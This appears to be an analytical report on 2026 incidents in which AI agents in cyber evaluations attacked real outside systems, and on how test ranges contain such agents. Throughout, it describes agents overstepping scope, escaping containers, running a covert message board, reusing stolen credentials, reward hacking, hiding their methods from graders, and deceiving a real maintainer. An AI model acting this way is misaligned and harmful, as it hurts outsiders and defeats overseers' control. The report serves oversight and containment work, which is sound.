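The agents' activity began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The team stopped every run within an hour. The alert came from general security monitoring, since AISI had no system for watching the agents' behaviour during the test. AISI also had not put detailed limits on where the agents could go online.

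The agents never tried to break out of their sandbox or attack AISI's own systems, and AISI does not present this as an escape. AISI had left internet access open, had not told the agents to avoid social engineering, and in some runs had given them faulty instructions that made the task look impossible by legitimate means. AISI is not sure when the agent understood that its actions were real. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI still considers the Mythos 5 episode its clearest example of an agent behaving in a sustained, potentially deceptive way towards a real person without being told to. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the institute has since searched about 40,000 older transcripts for similar behaviour.

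### Comparing the three cases

| | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Anthropic and Irregular | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Internet access** | Blocked, but agents exploited a shared service to get out | Open by mistake | Open by design |
| **What the agent was told** | Use only the specified vulnerability | This is a simulation with no internet access; no limits on where to look for the flag | Solve the range; no instruction to avoid social engineering or restrict internet use |
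| **Who was harmed** | Hugging Face, users of several outside services, and OpenAI | Three organisations, plus those in the fourth incident | No harm found; agents targeted developers and a software project |
| **Who noticed first** | Hugging Face | Anthropic, in a search of old records | AISI's security team |

OpenAI's agents did the most damage despite having the clearest instructions and the strongest barriers, so this kind of incident can happen without an open connection. Anthropic says that its Claude models, by contrast, broke in using basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords, which much less capable agents could also manage if someone left a connection open.

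#### Why the rates don't line up

AISI's figures allow a rough comparison between models. Of the 122 runs, 43 used Mythos 5 and 35 used GPT-5.6 Sol. Both of Sol's unauthorised actions happened in one run, so the other nine runs with unauthorised actions must have been Mythos 5's.

- Mythos 5: 9 of 43 runs, or about 21%
- GPT-5.6 Sol: 1 of 35 runs, or about 3%
- The other five models: 0 of 44 runs

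If Mythos 5 and Sol had the same tendency to misbehave and every run were independent, a gap at least this large in the same direction would arise by chance less than 2% of the time. But the runs were not independent, because one agent left public messages offering to cooperate and explaining how to reuse its accounts, and later agents found and used them. Some of the nine Mythos 5 runs may have gone wrong because an earlier one did. The figures are a reason to watch Mythos 5 more closely, but not a reliable estimate of how often it misbehaves.

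Anthropic's six runs in 141,006 are about one in 23,500, while AISI's ten in 122 are about one in 12. These rates don't show that agents misbehaved almost 2,000 times as often in AISI's test.

The two organisations counted different events. Anthropic counted runs in which Claude gained access to a real system. AISI counted any unauthorised action against a real target, even if it failed, and its most serious cases all failed. Under Anthropic's definition, AISI might have reported very few incidents or none.

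The runs also differed. Every AISI agent had a working internet connection and a hard problem to solve. Anthropic's total covers a wide range of tests in which Claude might have had a connection, and many of those runs may have offered no opportunity to attack anything real. AISI had few enough runs for experts to examine them closely, whereas Anthropic relied on an automated search that is now known to have missed an incident.

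The same model can produce very different rates in different tests, because the situation can matter as much as the model. Anthropic later built a simulated exercise that had no solution within the permitted scope, and Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time.

### How much of a self-improvement loop was there?

The research model that led the attack on Hugging Face had learned some of its habits in training. OpenAI traced them back to 8 May, when an agent in a reinforcement learning run needed online files it could not reach. The agent tried to break into Artifactory, failed, and accidentally left a file there. Four days later, another agent deliberately left a note in Artifactory asking whether anyone had a missing file. Other agents found such notes and began to reply.

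By 26 May, agents were using these exchanges to help reach the internet. In late June, agents working on ExploitGym gained administrator access to Artifactory, and on 4 July their traffic crashed it. OpenAI rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the messages, and restarted its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July. Agents had a new message board running the next day.

Erasing the message board could not remove what the model had already learned. OpenAI says it trained the research model during the weeks when agents had the board and the unintended internet access. Training also rewarded some cheating. In one task, an agent had to recreate software without seeing the original. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely.

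OpenAI reviewed the records of a training run that contributed to the research model. Agents probed forbidden parts of their environment more often as the run went on. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data, rose sharply. This is good evidence that these behaviours increased during training, but weaker evidence that they caused the July attack. OpenAI says only that reinforcing them may have contributed. Wijk and colleagues could not check this because training was outside the scope of their investigation.

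The July runs were evaluations, which measure a model without training it, but the agents still improved by storing what they found. The message board held stolen credentials, working tools and the results of earlier experiments, so new agents could build on what others had done. It worked much like a strategy library, although nobody had designed it as one. On 19 July, agents running on a different unreleased model also used this stored material, regaining administrator access with keys and code left over from the earlier attack.

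The agents had no score to learn from. They believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained each flag, and they attacked Hugging Face partly to find a way around that check. OpenAI's version of the scorer had no such check. Many agents already had the right flag, so days of hacking did not improve their results. In a designed loop, they would have learned this at once, and might have ended the attack sooner or looked for something more useful to steal.

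The other two cases had fewer of these features. In AISI's test, agents reused accounts and material that an earlier agent had left behind, which is a simple form of storage. In the Anthropic incidents, each Claude agent worked alone, in runs that lasted 10 to 34 hours. This was long enough for an agent to learn from its own failures, but it passed nothing on. Anthropic also searched its training records for biased reasoning and found examples, but they did not become more common as training went on.

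### Were the disclosures publicity?

Some people suspected that the companies were advertising. An AI that can break into a well-defended business sounds powerful, and both OpenAI and Anthropic sell AI for cybersecurity work. The law firm Pinsent Masons reported that unnamed commentators had asked whether the incidents were a stunt. Constellation Research, in *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried attacks*, links to its earlier article on the Anthropic case, which has the question "Real worry or marketing?" in its headline.

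It is very unlikely that anyone staged the OpenAI incident. Hugging Face announced the break-in five days before OpenAI admitted responsibility, and had already reported it to the police or other authorities. It later published its own reconstruction, matching its platform logs with some of the agents' logs, which it recovered from the outside sandbox they had attacked from. Wijk and colleagues, who took no payment from OpenAI apart from free use of its models, then read the agents' messages and transcripts. All of them would have had to cooperate to stage the incident. Staging it would also have been legally reckless, as Schneier, a security expert, asked why the US government was not charging OpenAI under its computer crime law.

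The Anthropic case depends more on the company's word, since the organisations it contacted had noticed nothing. But Anthropic's later statements made its models look worse, which makes it less likely that the disclosure was advertising. Anthropic has also signed an agreement giving METR broad access for an independent investigation. AISI is a government body with no model to sell, and GitHub, the website where AISI's agents approached the software project, confirmed that some of their actions had broken its rules.

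A milder version of the charge, that the companies used real incidents to promote themselves, is more plausible. In its first statement, OpenAI stressed the "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities" involved and encouraged security teams to apply for access to its models. In its July report, Anthropic listed ways its incidents differed from OpenAI's, mostly to its own advantage, and its later findings undercut part of that list. AISI described the behaviour as exactly what it exists to uncover. This is a reason to trust the logs and the outside investigators more than the first press statements, though it doesn't cast doubt on the break-ins themselves.

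Chaos Labs' *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script* accepts that the incidents are real and deserve scrutiny, but argues that the attention has fed a "dystopian narrative". It puts more of the blame on testers who gave agents internet access and relied on written instructions to contain them. This criticism fits the AISI test, but it fits the Hugging Face attack poorly, because OpenAI had blocked direct internet access and the agents found their own way out. *Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot* (2026), from the think tank CNAS, treats the Hugging Face attack as proof that AI systems can now do serious harm against their operators' wishes, and expects more such incidents.

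## Why do attacker agents go beyond their assigned scope?

In all of these incidents, the agents attacked outsiders while trying to complete the exercise testers had set them. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI report no agent with a goal of its own. They propose that the causes were what training rewarded, how the tests were designed, and how the models interpreted signs that their targets were real.

### Rewards that ignore the means

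If training rewards only the result, such as producing the right flag, it reinforces whatever behavior produced that result, including cheating. In one training task that OpenAI describes, an agent had to set a post's update time to a particular value on a test social media site, but the site offered no way to do this. The agent searched its surroundings, found that its browser had full control of the machine, used that control to change the time, and earned a reward for doing so.

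OpenAI found that cheating rose over the training runs that contributed to the July attack, though most of it was milder, such as looking up answers on public websites. Agents were especially likely to probe their surroundings when they lacked a tool or connection they needed. OpenAI tries to repair faulty tasks, but says it can't easily ensure that every task in such large training runs has a proper solution. An agent that is given enough faulty tasks can learn that breaking into something is a good way to finish them.

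Cheating is common outside OpenAI's training too. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

It is harder to show that these rewards caused the attacks. OpenAI reports a trend within its own training runs but describes no comparison run in which cheating went unrewarded. Biased reasoning did not increase during Anthropic's training runs, so the explanation has less support for Claude. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) suggest that training may have favoured models that reach whatever conclusion lets them finish the task. They work at AISI, had no access to Anthropic's training data, and call their evidence for this indirect.

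### Tasks that no model had solved

No model has ever produced a correct answer to 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks in OpenAI's tests. These unsolved tasks were only 22% of the total, but they made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. Dividing each group's share of the discussion by the number of tasks in the group gives a fair comparison:

- Unsolved: 93% ÷ 198 tasks = 0.47% per task
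- Solved: 7% ÷ 700 tasks = 0.01% per task

An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed on the board as a solved one. OpenAI does not say how many tasks were discussed in total, but because only 198 tasks were unsolved, the board can have covered at most about 212, including no more than 15 of the 700 solved ones.

This very strong association fits the idea that agents look for forbidden routes when they are stuck, but it does not prove that unsolved tasks caused the behaviour. Stuck agents keep working, so they have more time to find the message board than agents that solve their task and can stop. Discussion may also have spread by itself, because a question about one task gives other agents a reason to reply. The figure measures what agents discussed, and an agent could discuss a task without attacking anyone. The 198 tasks may not have been impossible either,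 since a better model might solve some of them.

An experiment by Anthropic gives more direct evidence about the cause. Its internal research model had begun attacking outsiders after its assigned target shut down. Anthropic replayed the run with an added instruction that let the model end the task without penalty if the environment had failed, provided it gave a valid reason. When the replay started from the point where the model discovered the shutdown, the model quit within four turns every time. When the replay started later, as the model was considering whether the internet was real, the model quit within ten turns only 40% of the time. The lack of an acceptable way to stop probably contributed to this model going out of scope.

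Impossible tasks cannot be the whole explanation. AISI says some of its agents took unauthorised actions even when they had the instructions needed to solve the task as intended. Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face already had the correct flag.

### Long runs and other agents

OpenAI let some agents reason for far longer than its public products allow. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to join the message board, although the effect of reasoning time is hard to separate from that of task difficulty because hard tasks take longer.

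An agent that rarely misbehaves is still more likely to leave its scope at some point in a longer run. Mythos 5 took about 1,880 actions in the run in which it published a malicious software package. In a run of that length, an agent with an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of leaving its scope at each action would have about an 85% chance of doing so at least once.

An agent's earlier choices seem to affect how it interprets later evidence. At many points in the record of the Mythos 5 run, Anthropic asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after the model had committed to publishing the package, it acknowledged the possibility in up to 88% of answers. This fell to around 15% about 180 actions later, and to near zero when the package went online. Nothing the model had learned in between justified its growing confidence that real systems would not be affected.

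Other agents can also lead an agent away from its task. OpenAI trains its frontier models to cooperate through an official messaging tool, and believes this training also led them to cooperate where the tool was unavailable. OpenAI says the messages on the July board led agents to deviate from their goals.

The best evidence that agents go beyond their scope because of other agents is that more than 90% of the agents established on the board quickly joined the attack. But that figure leaves out agents that never used the board, and those that did may already have been more willing to break rules. Agents can also exceed their scope without other agents around, since each Claude agent in Anthropic's incidents worked alone.

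### Did the models believe it was all a simulation?

Anthropic had told all three Claude models in its first disclosed incidents that they were in a simulation, but they did not all react the same way when they saw signs that their targets were real.

- **Claude Opus 4.7** recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise, because it was reachable and shared a name with the fictional target. In replays with clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.
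- **Claude Mythos 5** noted early on that uploading the package to the real internet would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then talked itself out of the idea that the internet was real. One of its reasons was that the systems showed a date in 2026, which was the correct year.
- **The internal research model** tested whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was a replica. In replays from the point where it eventually stopped, it did so within ten actions only 5.5% of the time, but it always stopped when Anthropic inserted a statement into its reasoning that the company was real.

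A false belief about the environment explains some cases better than others. Opus 4.7 correctly identified the company as real, so its mistake was mainly about permission.

Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the run, without the earlier context. The copies judged 79% of it to be evidence of a real system. During the run, the original model had clearly judged the system to be real in only about 1% of its actions. This comparison probably overstates the bias, because the original model had been told there was no internet access, which gave it some reason to discount what it saw.

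In a second, more convincing test, Anthropic replayed the moment just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package and added stronger signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model said its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still acted outside its sandbox about 45% of the time, much the same as before.

Järviniemi and colleagues found similar problems in the run where Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project. When they asked the model whether the project's maintainer was real, it often gave bad reasons for saying no. In 90% of its answers, for example, it cited a file of instructions for AI coding assistants as evidence, though many human developers keep such files. The researchers listed 15 kinds of invalid argument, and Mythos 5 used more of them on average than any other model they tested.

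All the invalid arguments supported the view that the maintainer was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues take this as a sign of "motivated reasoning", in which a model favours conclusions that allow it to carry on. The one-sidedness is weaker evidence than it looks, because the maintainer was real and a model that said so had good arguments available. The comparison with other models is stronger evidence. Mythos 5 made more of these errors than several less capable Claude models, so lack of ability does not explain them.

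### Misaligned models or badly run tests?

The three organisations first described their incidents in different ways, and two have since become more critical of the models.

| Organisation | First detailed reading | Later reading |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in a rare combination of circumstances | No change reported |
| Anthropic, on its own cases | Closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure | Biased reasoning and recklessness |
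| AISI | A "mixed picture", with doubt about when the agent knew its actions were real | Motivated reasoning, and behaviour that contradicted the model's own judgement of harm |

These readings partly answer different questions. An open internet connection explains how an agent could reach a real company, while the model's alignment helps explain why it attacked. Both were necessary in Anthropic's incidents, which the company says properly sealed test environments would have prevented. The operational reading is weaker for OpenAI's incidents because its agents exploited software flaws to get online.

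Anthropic judged the AISI case more harshly than it had first judged its own. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (October 2026) calls the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty". *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Anthropic also found severe overreach. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, so a mistaken connection could not explain the behaviour. Mythos 5 had also tried to deceive a particular person for an extended period, which is harder to excuse as a misunderstanding of the network.

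### Does stating the limits help?

Anthropic and AISI had not stated some of the limits that agents crossed, and AISI says it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed such instructions. But OpenAI's agents also broke a written rule.

Two later tests seem to give conflicting results on how much written limits help. In one, OpenAI measured how often a model working on ExploitGym compromised systems outside its scope. It compared a light, general system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives at the start) with the fuller prompt and harness from Codex, its coding product. The Codex prompt encourages the model to stay within bounds and avoid harm. In preliminary experiments, the Codex setup could reduce the rate of out-of-scope compromise more than 100-fold.

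That is a large effect, but OpenAI gives neither the underlying rates nor the model's name. Even a 100-fold reduction may leave some attacks when a lab runs tens of thousands of agents. The same reduction in the roughly 700 agents that joined the Hugging Face attack would have left about seven.

UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes the other test, the replay study by Järviniemi and colleagues. The researchers started from a summary of the agent's work up to just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code. A harness normally writes such a summary when the full record grows too long. They added up to 16 clarifications, which indicated or stated that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test and that the agent was on the real internet. The model then continued for up to 50 turns in a simulated environment, with 25 runs at each level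 of clarification.

When given about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually said, if asked, that attacking would harm a real person and was out of scope, but the attack rate did not fall. Even with all 16 clarifications, the model continued the attack in every run.

| | OpenAI's test | AISI's replay |
|---|---|---|
| **What changed** | The system prompt and harness together | Facts in a summary of earlier work |
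| **What the model learned** | Rules about staying within bounds | The target was real and unrelated to the test |
| **When it learned this** | At the start of the task | After it had already planned the attack |
| **Effect** | Out-of-scope compromise could fall more than 100-fold | No fall in Mythos 5's attack rate |

The results are compatible because OpenAI added rules and AISI mainly added facts. When the AISI researchers also put a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" into the summary, Mythos 5 continued in only 3 of 25 runs, so the prohibition stopped most of the attacks that 16 facts about the target had not. The three remaining attacks are still worrying, although testers would usually put such a rule in the prompt itself, where it might have more effect.

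The Codex harness may also have contributed to OpenAI's result. OpenAI changed the harness and the prompt together, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the written limits. Starting afresh probably helped too, because the model had no existing attack plan to abandon.

Anthropic's replays show that a written limit can quickly become less effective. Mythos 5 never stopped without a reminder that only the systems named in its task were in scope. It stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it read before acting, 55% of the time when it had taken one more turn since the reminder, and 40% of the time after three turns.

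A plain statement of fact can change an agent's behavior if it appears at the right moment. In another set of Anthropic replays, the latest tool result included a line stating that a host was live on the public internet. Mythos 5 then never uploaded the package by its original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do so. The AISI clarifications may have had less effect because they were part of a long summary that also described the attack plan.

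Järviniemi and colleagues also tested eight models in 100 simulated hacking exercises, each with a target described as in scope. They recorded how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider and, when it didn't, the main reason it gave.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
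| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

Naming the permitted target was not enough to keep several of these models within scope. A model's reasons for holding back also matter. GPT-5.5 delivered no attacks, but mostly because the attack looked too difficult, so it might attack in an easier environment or if it were more skilled. The later GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra both had higher attack rates.

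The GPT-6 Astra figure needs the most caution because the model correctly stated in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated, and it might behave differently if it thought they were real. This does not excuse its actions, since UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that it had been asked only to complete a cyber evaluation. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to take such behaviour seriously even when a model says it is in a simulation, because Mythos 5 also said this while attacking a real person.

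### Could training fix the problem?

One remedy is to reward an agent for stopping safely when it cannot finish within its limits. If an agent gets no reward for honestly reporting that a task is broken but full reward for cheating successfully, reinforcement learning will favour cheating. Anthropic's experiment with a penalty-free exit suggests that at least one model would readily take a better option, although the experiment changed only the model's instructions, not its training.

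A model that is allowed to exit a task might learn to give up too soon. OpenAI considers persistence crucial for complex problems, and a hard task can look impossible for a long time before an agent solves it. Anthropic's exit required a valid justification, but training would need a way to judge whether each justification was good. Repairing or removing faulty tasks avoids some of these problems, and Anthropic says it has renewed its efforts to do so.

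Another remedy is to use graders that judge the means as well as the result. OpenAI plans to use alignment reward models, which discourage unsafe conduct, throughout the reinforcement learning of its most capable models. It also plans to set thresholds for intervening in a training run when misconduct becomes serious, and to train models to resist messages from unverified sources. Its technical report gives no results for these measures.

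Such graders have to distinguish cheating from ingenuity, which is hard because, as OpenAI notes, a hidden shortcut is sometimes what a user wants. Agents may also learn to hide forbidden methods from the grader. In the July attack, some agents tried to hide how they had found their flags by altering their records or planting code in the scorer's environment. OpenAI found that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors use, but a grader that is easily fooled could reward concealment.

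Some evidence suggests that training can help. Anthropic found that adding more alignment training environments reduced biased reasoning on a test kept out of training. In the simulated exercise where Mythos 5 misbehaved about 80% of the time, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severe or similar out-of-bounds actions about 30% of the time. The drop was larger in the AISI exercises.

The newer models may behave better partly because they recognise the test. Mythos 5 mentioned that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of its AISI runs, while the later Claude models did so much more often. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether improved training or awareness of being tested explains the change. Anthropic's training experiment supports the training explanation, but it measured biased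 reasoning, which is only one of the proposed causes. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot confidently attribute the fall in unauthorised actions to better alignment.

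## How are cyber ranges meant to contain an attacker agent?

Better training may make an attacker agent less likely to leave its scope, but labs can't yet rely on that, so the test environment has to contain the agent even when it tries to attack something outside. AISI concluded from its own incident that good containment should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries. Many containment methods are older than AI agents, because organisations have long hired people to break into their systems and have had to keep those people within limits.

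### What human testers agree beforehand

The standard US reference for such work is NIST's *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (2008), usually called SP 800-115. It advises testers and their clients to agree on rules of engagement before a test begins. These are detailed constraints on the test, and they also give the testers authority to carry out the listed activities without asking again each time. The guide's template covers:

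- who authorises the test, with signatures
- which systems the testers may attack and which they must leave alone
- which methods they may use, including whether they may try to deceive staff
- whom to contact, and when to stop, if something goes wrong
- how to handle the data they collect.

After a test, testers normally remove the accounts and tools they left on the target. NIST's guidance on cyber ranges describes a simulated internet where trainees can legally try out attacks.

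Authorisation and target lists carry over well to AI agents. A lab can get written consent from the owner of a range as it would from any client, and software can enforce a target list by blocking traffic to every other address. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), a set of ten voluntary practices from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, recommends that labs give agents instructions stating the scope and rules of engagement, and that they restrict network access to a strict list of approved destinations where possible.

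Emergency contacts and clean-up need more adapting. An agent that causes an accident is unlikely to report it, so its victims need a way to reach the lab. Hugging Face could tell that an AI agent system had attacked it, but not whose system it was. The three US agencies therefore recommend channels through which outsiders can report incidents. They also recommend single-use infrastructure where possible, so that nothing remains in the range for the next agent to find. This doesn't remove anything an agent leaves outside the range. AISI had to work with GitHub to remove what its agents had left there, and by then other agents had already reused some of it.

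Rules of engagement rely on the tester's judgement, which is the part that carries over least well to agents. They assume that a tester who comes across an unlisted system will notice, stop and ask. A human has strong reasons to do so, including the risk of prosecution. Claude Opus 4.7 noticed that its target was a real company but carried on. There is also usually no one for an agent to ask. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that the firm typically has 48 to 72 hours to test a model, and that testing before a release involves at least thousands of simulations.

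### How DARPA isolated its hacking machines

The US military research agency DARPA faced a version of this problem ten years earlier, in the August 2016 final of its Cyber Grand Challenge in Las Vegas. Seven computers attacked one another's programs and defended their own without human help. The machines had no network connection to the outside world, a separation known as an air gap. A robotic arm carried the results across the gap on discs.

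DARPA also built an operating system, DECREE, for the contest. Programs on it could make only seven kinds of request to the system, whereas Linux offers several hundred. Attacks written for DECREE did not work on ordinary computers, so they would have been useless there even if they had leaked from the contest's isolated machines.

The software was less realistic because nobody outside the contest used it. DARPA's later AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025, used real open-source programs with planted flaws. The finalists' systems also found 18 genuine flaws, which had to be reported to the programs' maintainers. An air gap could not have made knowledge of those flaws harmless, because people outside the contest used the same programs.

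### The layers of a range

Labs now tend to stack several weaker barriers instead of relying on one air gap. The benefit depends on the barriers failing independently. If two barriers each failed independently in 1% of runs, both would fail in one run in 10,000. Over 30,000 runs, a lab would still expect about three breaches, and far more if a single flaw could defeat both barriers.

The innermost layer is the sandbox, which should stop the agent's code from reaching the machine underneath. OpenAI ran its agents in containers, a light form of sandbox. Containers on one machine share the core of its operating system, so a flaw in that core can let an agent out. On 9 July, two agents working separately took full control of the virtual machine that held their sandbox. Ten days later, agents used a recently published flaw to get out of a container and take over a machine in OpenAI's research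 cluster. AISI used virtual machines, which don't share an operating system core with the host. No agent escaped from them, but none tried to, so the incident barely tested them.

AISI's sandboxing guidelines recommend tailoring the sandbox to each evaluation's design. Its toolkit, *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* (2025), separates three kinds of isolation: which tools the model can use, how well the sandbox protects the host machine, and what the sandbox can reach over a network. A range can isolate an agent well in one way and poorly in another. In AISI's July test, for example, the virtual machines protected AISI's own systems, but the agents could access the whole internet.

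Outbound network control should stop an agent from contacting anything outside the range. It failed in a different way in each of the 2026 cases. AISI had left the connection open on purpose. EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* reports that Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, told Bloomberg that nobody had configured the isolation controls for the affected tests. OpenAI's controls at first blocked one of the agents that had taken over its virtual machine on 9 July, but that agent then got online through a service it was allowed to use.

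An agent with enough access can also change the network meant to contain it, which makes the network less useful as a barrier. On 19 July, agents with administrator rights created new public entry points in OpenAI's cloud, which may have exposed part of its internal systems to internet traffic.

Shared services give agents what they need, such as software packages, without a direct connection to the internet. OpenAI's package service, Artifactory, was supposed to make agents' access to the internet narrower and easier to control. But many agents could write to it, so it also connected agents that were meant to work alone. In May, agents set up their first message board there using only the access OpenAI had given them. One agent also replaced a trusted piece of software in Artifactory with its own version. Other tests might have run that version, but OpenAI found no evidence that any did.

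Credentials should limit what an agent can do within a service. Many of OpenAI's research workloads shared one credential for Artifactory, and in June agents exploited a flaw to gain administrator access with it. OpenAI stopped giving the shared credential to new workloads in early July and blocked the vulnerable routes, but agents found a different flaw within days. *Securing AI testing environments*, which the Australian government published as guidance in November 2026, recommends short-lived credentials that testers can quickly revoke. These measures only help with credentials that the lab issues. The agents that attacked Hugging Face used credentials that people had accidentally exposed online, and in AISI's test GPT-5.6 Sol reused one that another company's agent had left in public.

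Fictional names are meant to keep an attack aimed at a made-up target. Irregular normally checks that no real company or website uses the name, but it missed a little-known site in the case that affected several labs. In that case, the instructions also gave agents the fictional target's internal addresses, and nearly all runs stayed inside the simulation. Irregular points out that someone can register a matching name after the check. Since 1999, internet standards have reserved a few endings, such as .test and .example, that no public website can use. Using these endings prevents a fictional name from matching a real site, but it also makes it obvious that the target is artificial.

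Finally, instructions should specify what the agent may attack. AISI's prompt listed the networks in scope and named several systems that were out of scope, as OpenAI disclosed in August. It didn't explain how agents could use the internet, so many systems were on neither list. A false statement, such as Anthropic's assurance that there was no internet access, can be worse than saying nothing. The Australian guidance warns against relying solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards, and these cases support that warning.

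### Realism or containment?

A fully sealed range is safer but can be a worse test. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) points out that real attackers typically have full internet access, so a test without it may not represent a realistic risk. If the test makes a model look weaker than it is, the lab may release the model with inadequate safeguards. AISI allowed internet access partly to avoid such an underestimate. Irregular also argues that controlled access is sometimes critical because threat scenarios are less realistic without it.

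Internet access can also distort a result, because an agent may look up an answer that it was supposed to work out. This matters a lot when testers want to know whether a model can discover new vulnerabilities by itself, but less when they want to know how much damage an attacker could do with every available resource, since real attackers can search the web too.

Testers can often supply a substitute for the live internet. In *International Joint Testing Exercise* (2026), Seah, Zheng and colleagues describe how government bodies from several countries tested agents on fraud and data leaks. Every tool was synthetic, so an agent could appear to send money or a message without really doing so. The testers accepted some loss of realism to avoid unexpected real-world effects. Simulated tools work best when the possible actions are few and predictable. A hacking agent may need any of thousands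 of programs, and its most interesting actions are often ones that nobody thought to simulate.

A local store of software packages could have supplied many of the tools that AISI's agents were meant to download. OpenAI's agents got out through such a store, but only after finding flaws in it. Even a flawed store makes an attack harder and gives the lab more chances to notice it.

AISI still values realism but has since changed its view on internet access. It says the risk had seemed acceptable with earlier models, and that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. All of its other evaluations already had detailed network controls. AISI now intends to justify each decision to allow internet access instead of allowing it by default. This seems sensible, because testers would have to explain what a live connection would add that a substitute could not.

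Irregular's defence of internet access does little to explain its own failure. The tests involved were supposed to be offline, so nobody had decided that realism was worth the risk. Semafor reported, citing a person familiar with the matter, that Irregular has cut off all internet access for the models it tests and won't restore it until it has a new containment process.

### Who is responsible for an outside range?

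Labs hire outside firms partly because those firms can build a wider variety of tests and assess the model independently. But the work of containment is then divided between the lab and the firm. Irregular built the ranges and chose the fictional names, while Anthropic supplied the prompt and a model without its usual classifiers. Neither company knew the machines were online, and Anthropic says checking every route to the internet beforehand would have helped reveal it.

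A shared supplier can also spread one mistake across an industry. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta each disclosed that their models had attacked real systems during Irregular's tests. An Irregular spokesperson would not give further details when a reporter asked whether any other clients were affected (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*).

Irregular attributes the problem to a single evaluation scenario and describes the disclosures as "not materially separate incidents". This seems to conflict with Anthropic's report, in which each of the first three incidents involved a different fictional scenario. An open connection may have been the common cause, but the agents did different things to different victims. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, made a similar objection in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over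 ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, saying that a shared root cause is not the same as a single incident.

Woodward also noticed that Irregular gives three explanations for the matching name: human error, an obscure website, and the possibility that new sites appear after a check. These explanations call for different remedies. Checking names again before every run would catch a new site but might not catch an old one that the original check missed. He added that the post gives no dates, names no one responsible for the fixes, and offers no criteria outsiders could use to verify them.

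The incidents were hard to find, as Irregular says. They occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns, and the logs were already full of attacks that the testers had asked for. But preventing the incidents would have been much easier. Lahav said Irregular corrected the configuration the same day. Matthew Mittelsteadt, a security expert at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told Semafor that keeping models off the internet during a test is a matter of "basic control measures".

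Anthropic has said it will approach the fixes as if it alone were responsible. This is reasonable, because the lab decides to remove a model's safeguards and usually knows best what the model can do without them. The range operator is still responsible for the range, because a lab that inspected and controlled every part of it would lose some of the independence it hired an outside operator to provide. OpenAI announced in August that it would review how it agrees scope with outside testers, assesses requests for internet access, and sets expectations for isolation, credentials and stopping a test. Each of these would put in writing something that the lab and the testers could otherwise misunderstand.

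### What has changed since the incidents?

The announcements mix finished work with plans. OpenAI's August report listed several measures as "changes made" but said the company was still implementing the wider security architecture. In October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* said the company had strengthened containment for both training and evaluation. On 1 October, AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reported that the institute had made the three changes it promised in August, completing the first phase of its work.

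| Organisation | Announced as done | Promised or under way when announced |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Virtual-machine sandboxes for high-risk code; two separate layers of network isolation; removal of Artifactory from the research environment; attacks on its own barriers | Replacing or restricting other shared services; continuous automated attacks on the barriers |
| AISI | Tighter internet controls; real-time monitoring; a review of how it designs tests | Further security work after the first phase |
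| Anthropic | Suspension of cyber evaluations in July while it investigated | More rigorous checks on vendors; wider monitoring of test records |
| Irregular | Affected evaluation disabled; configuration fixed | Name checks before each run; clearer agreements with labs; a white paper on safe testing |

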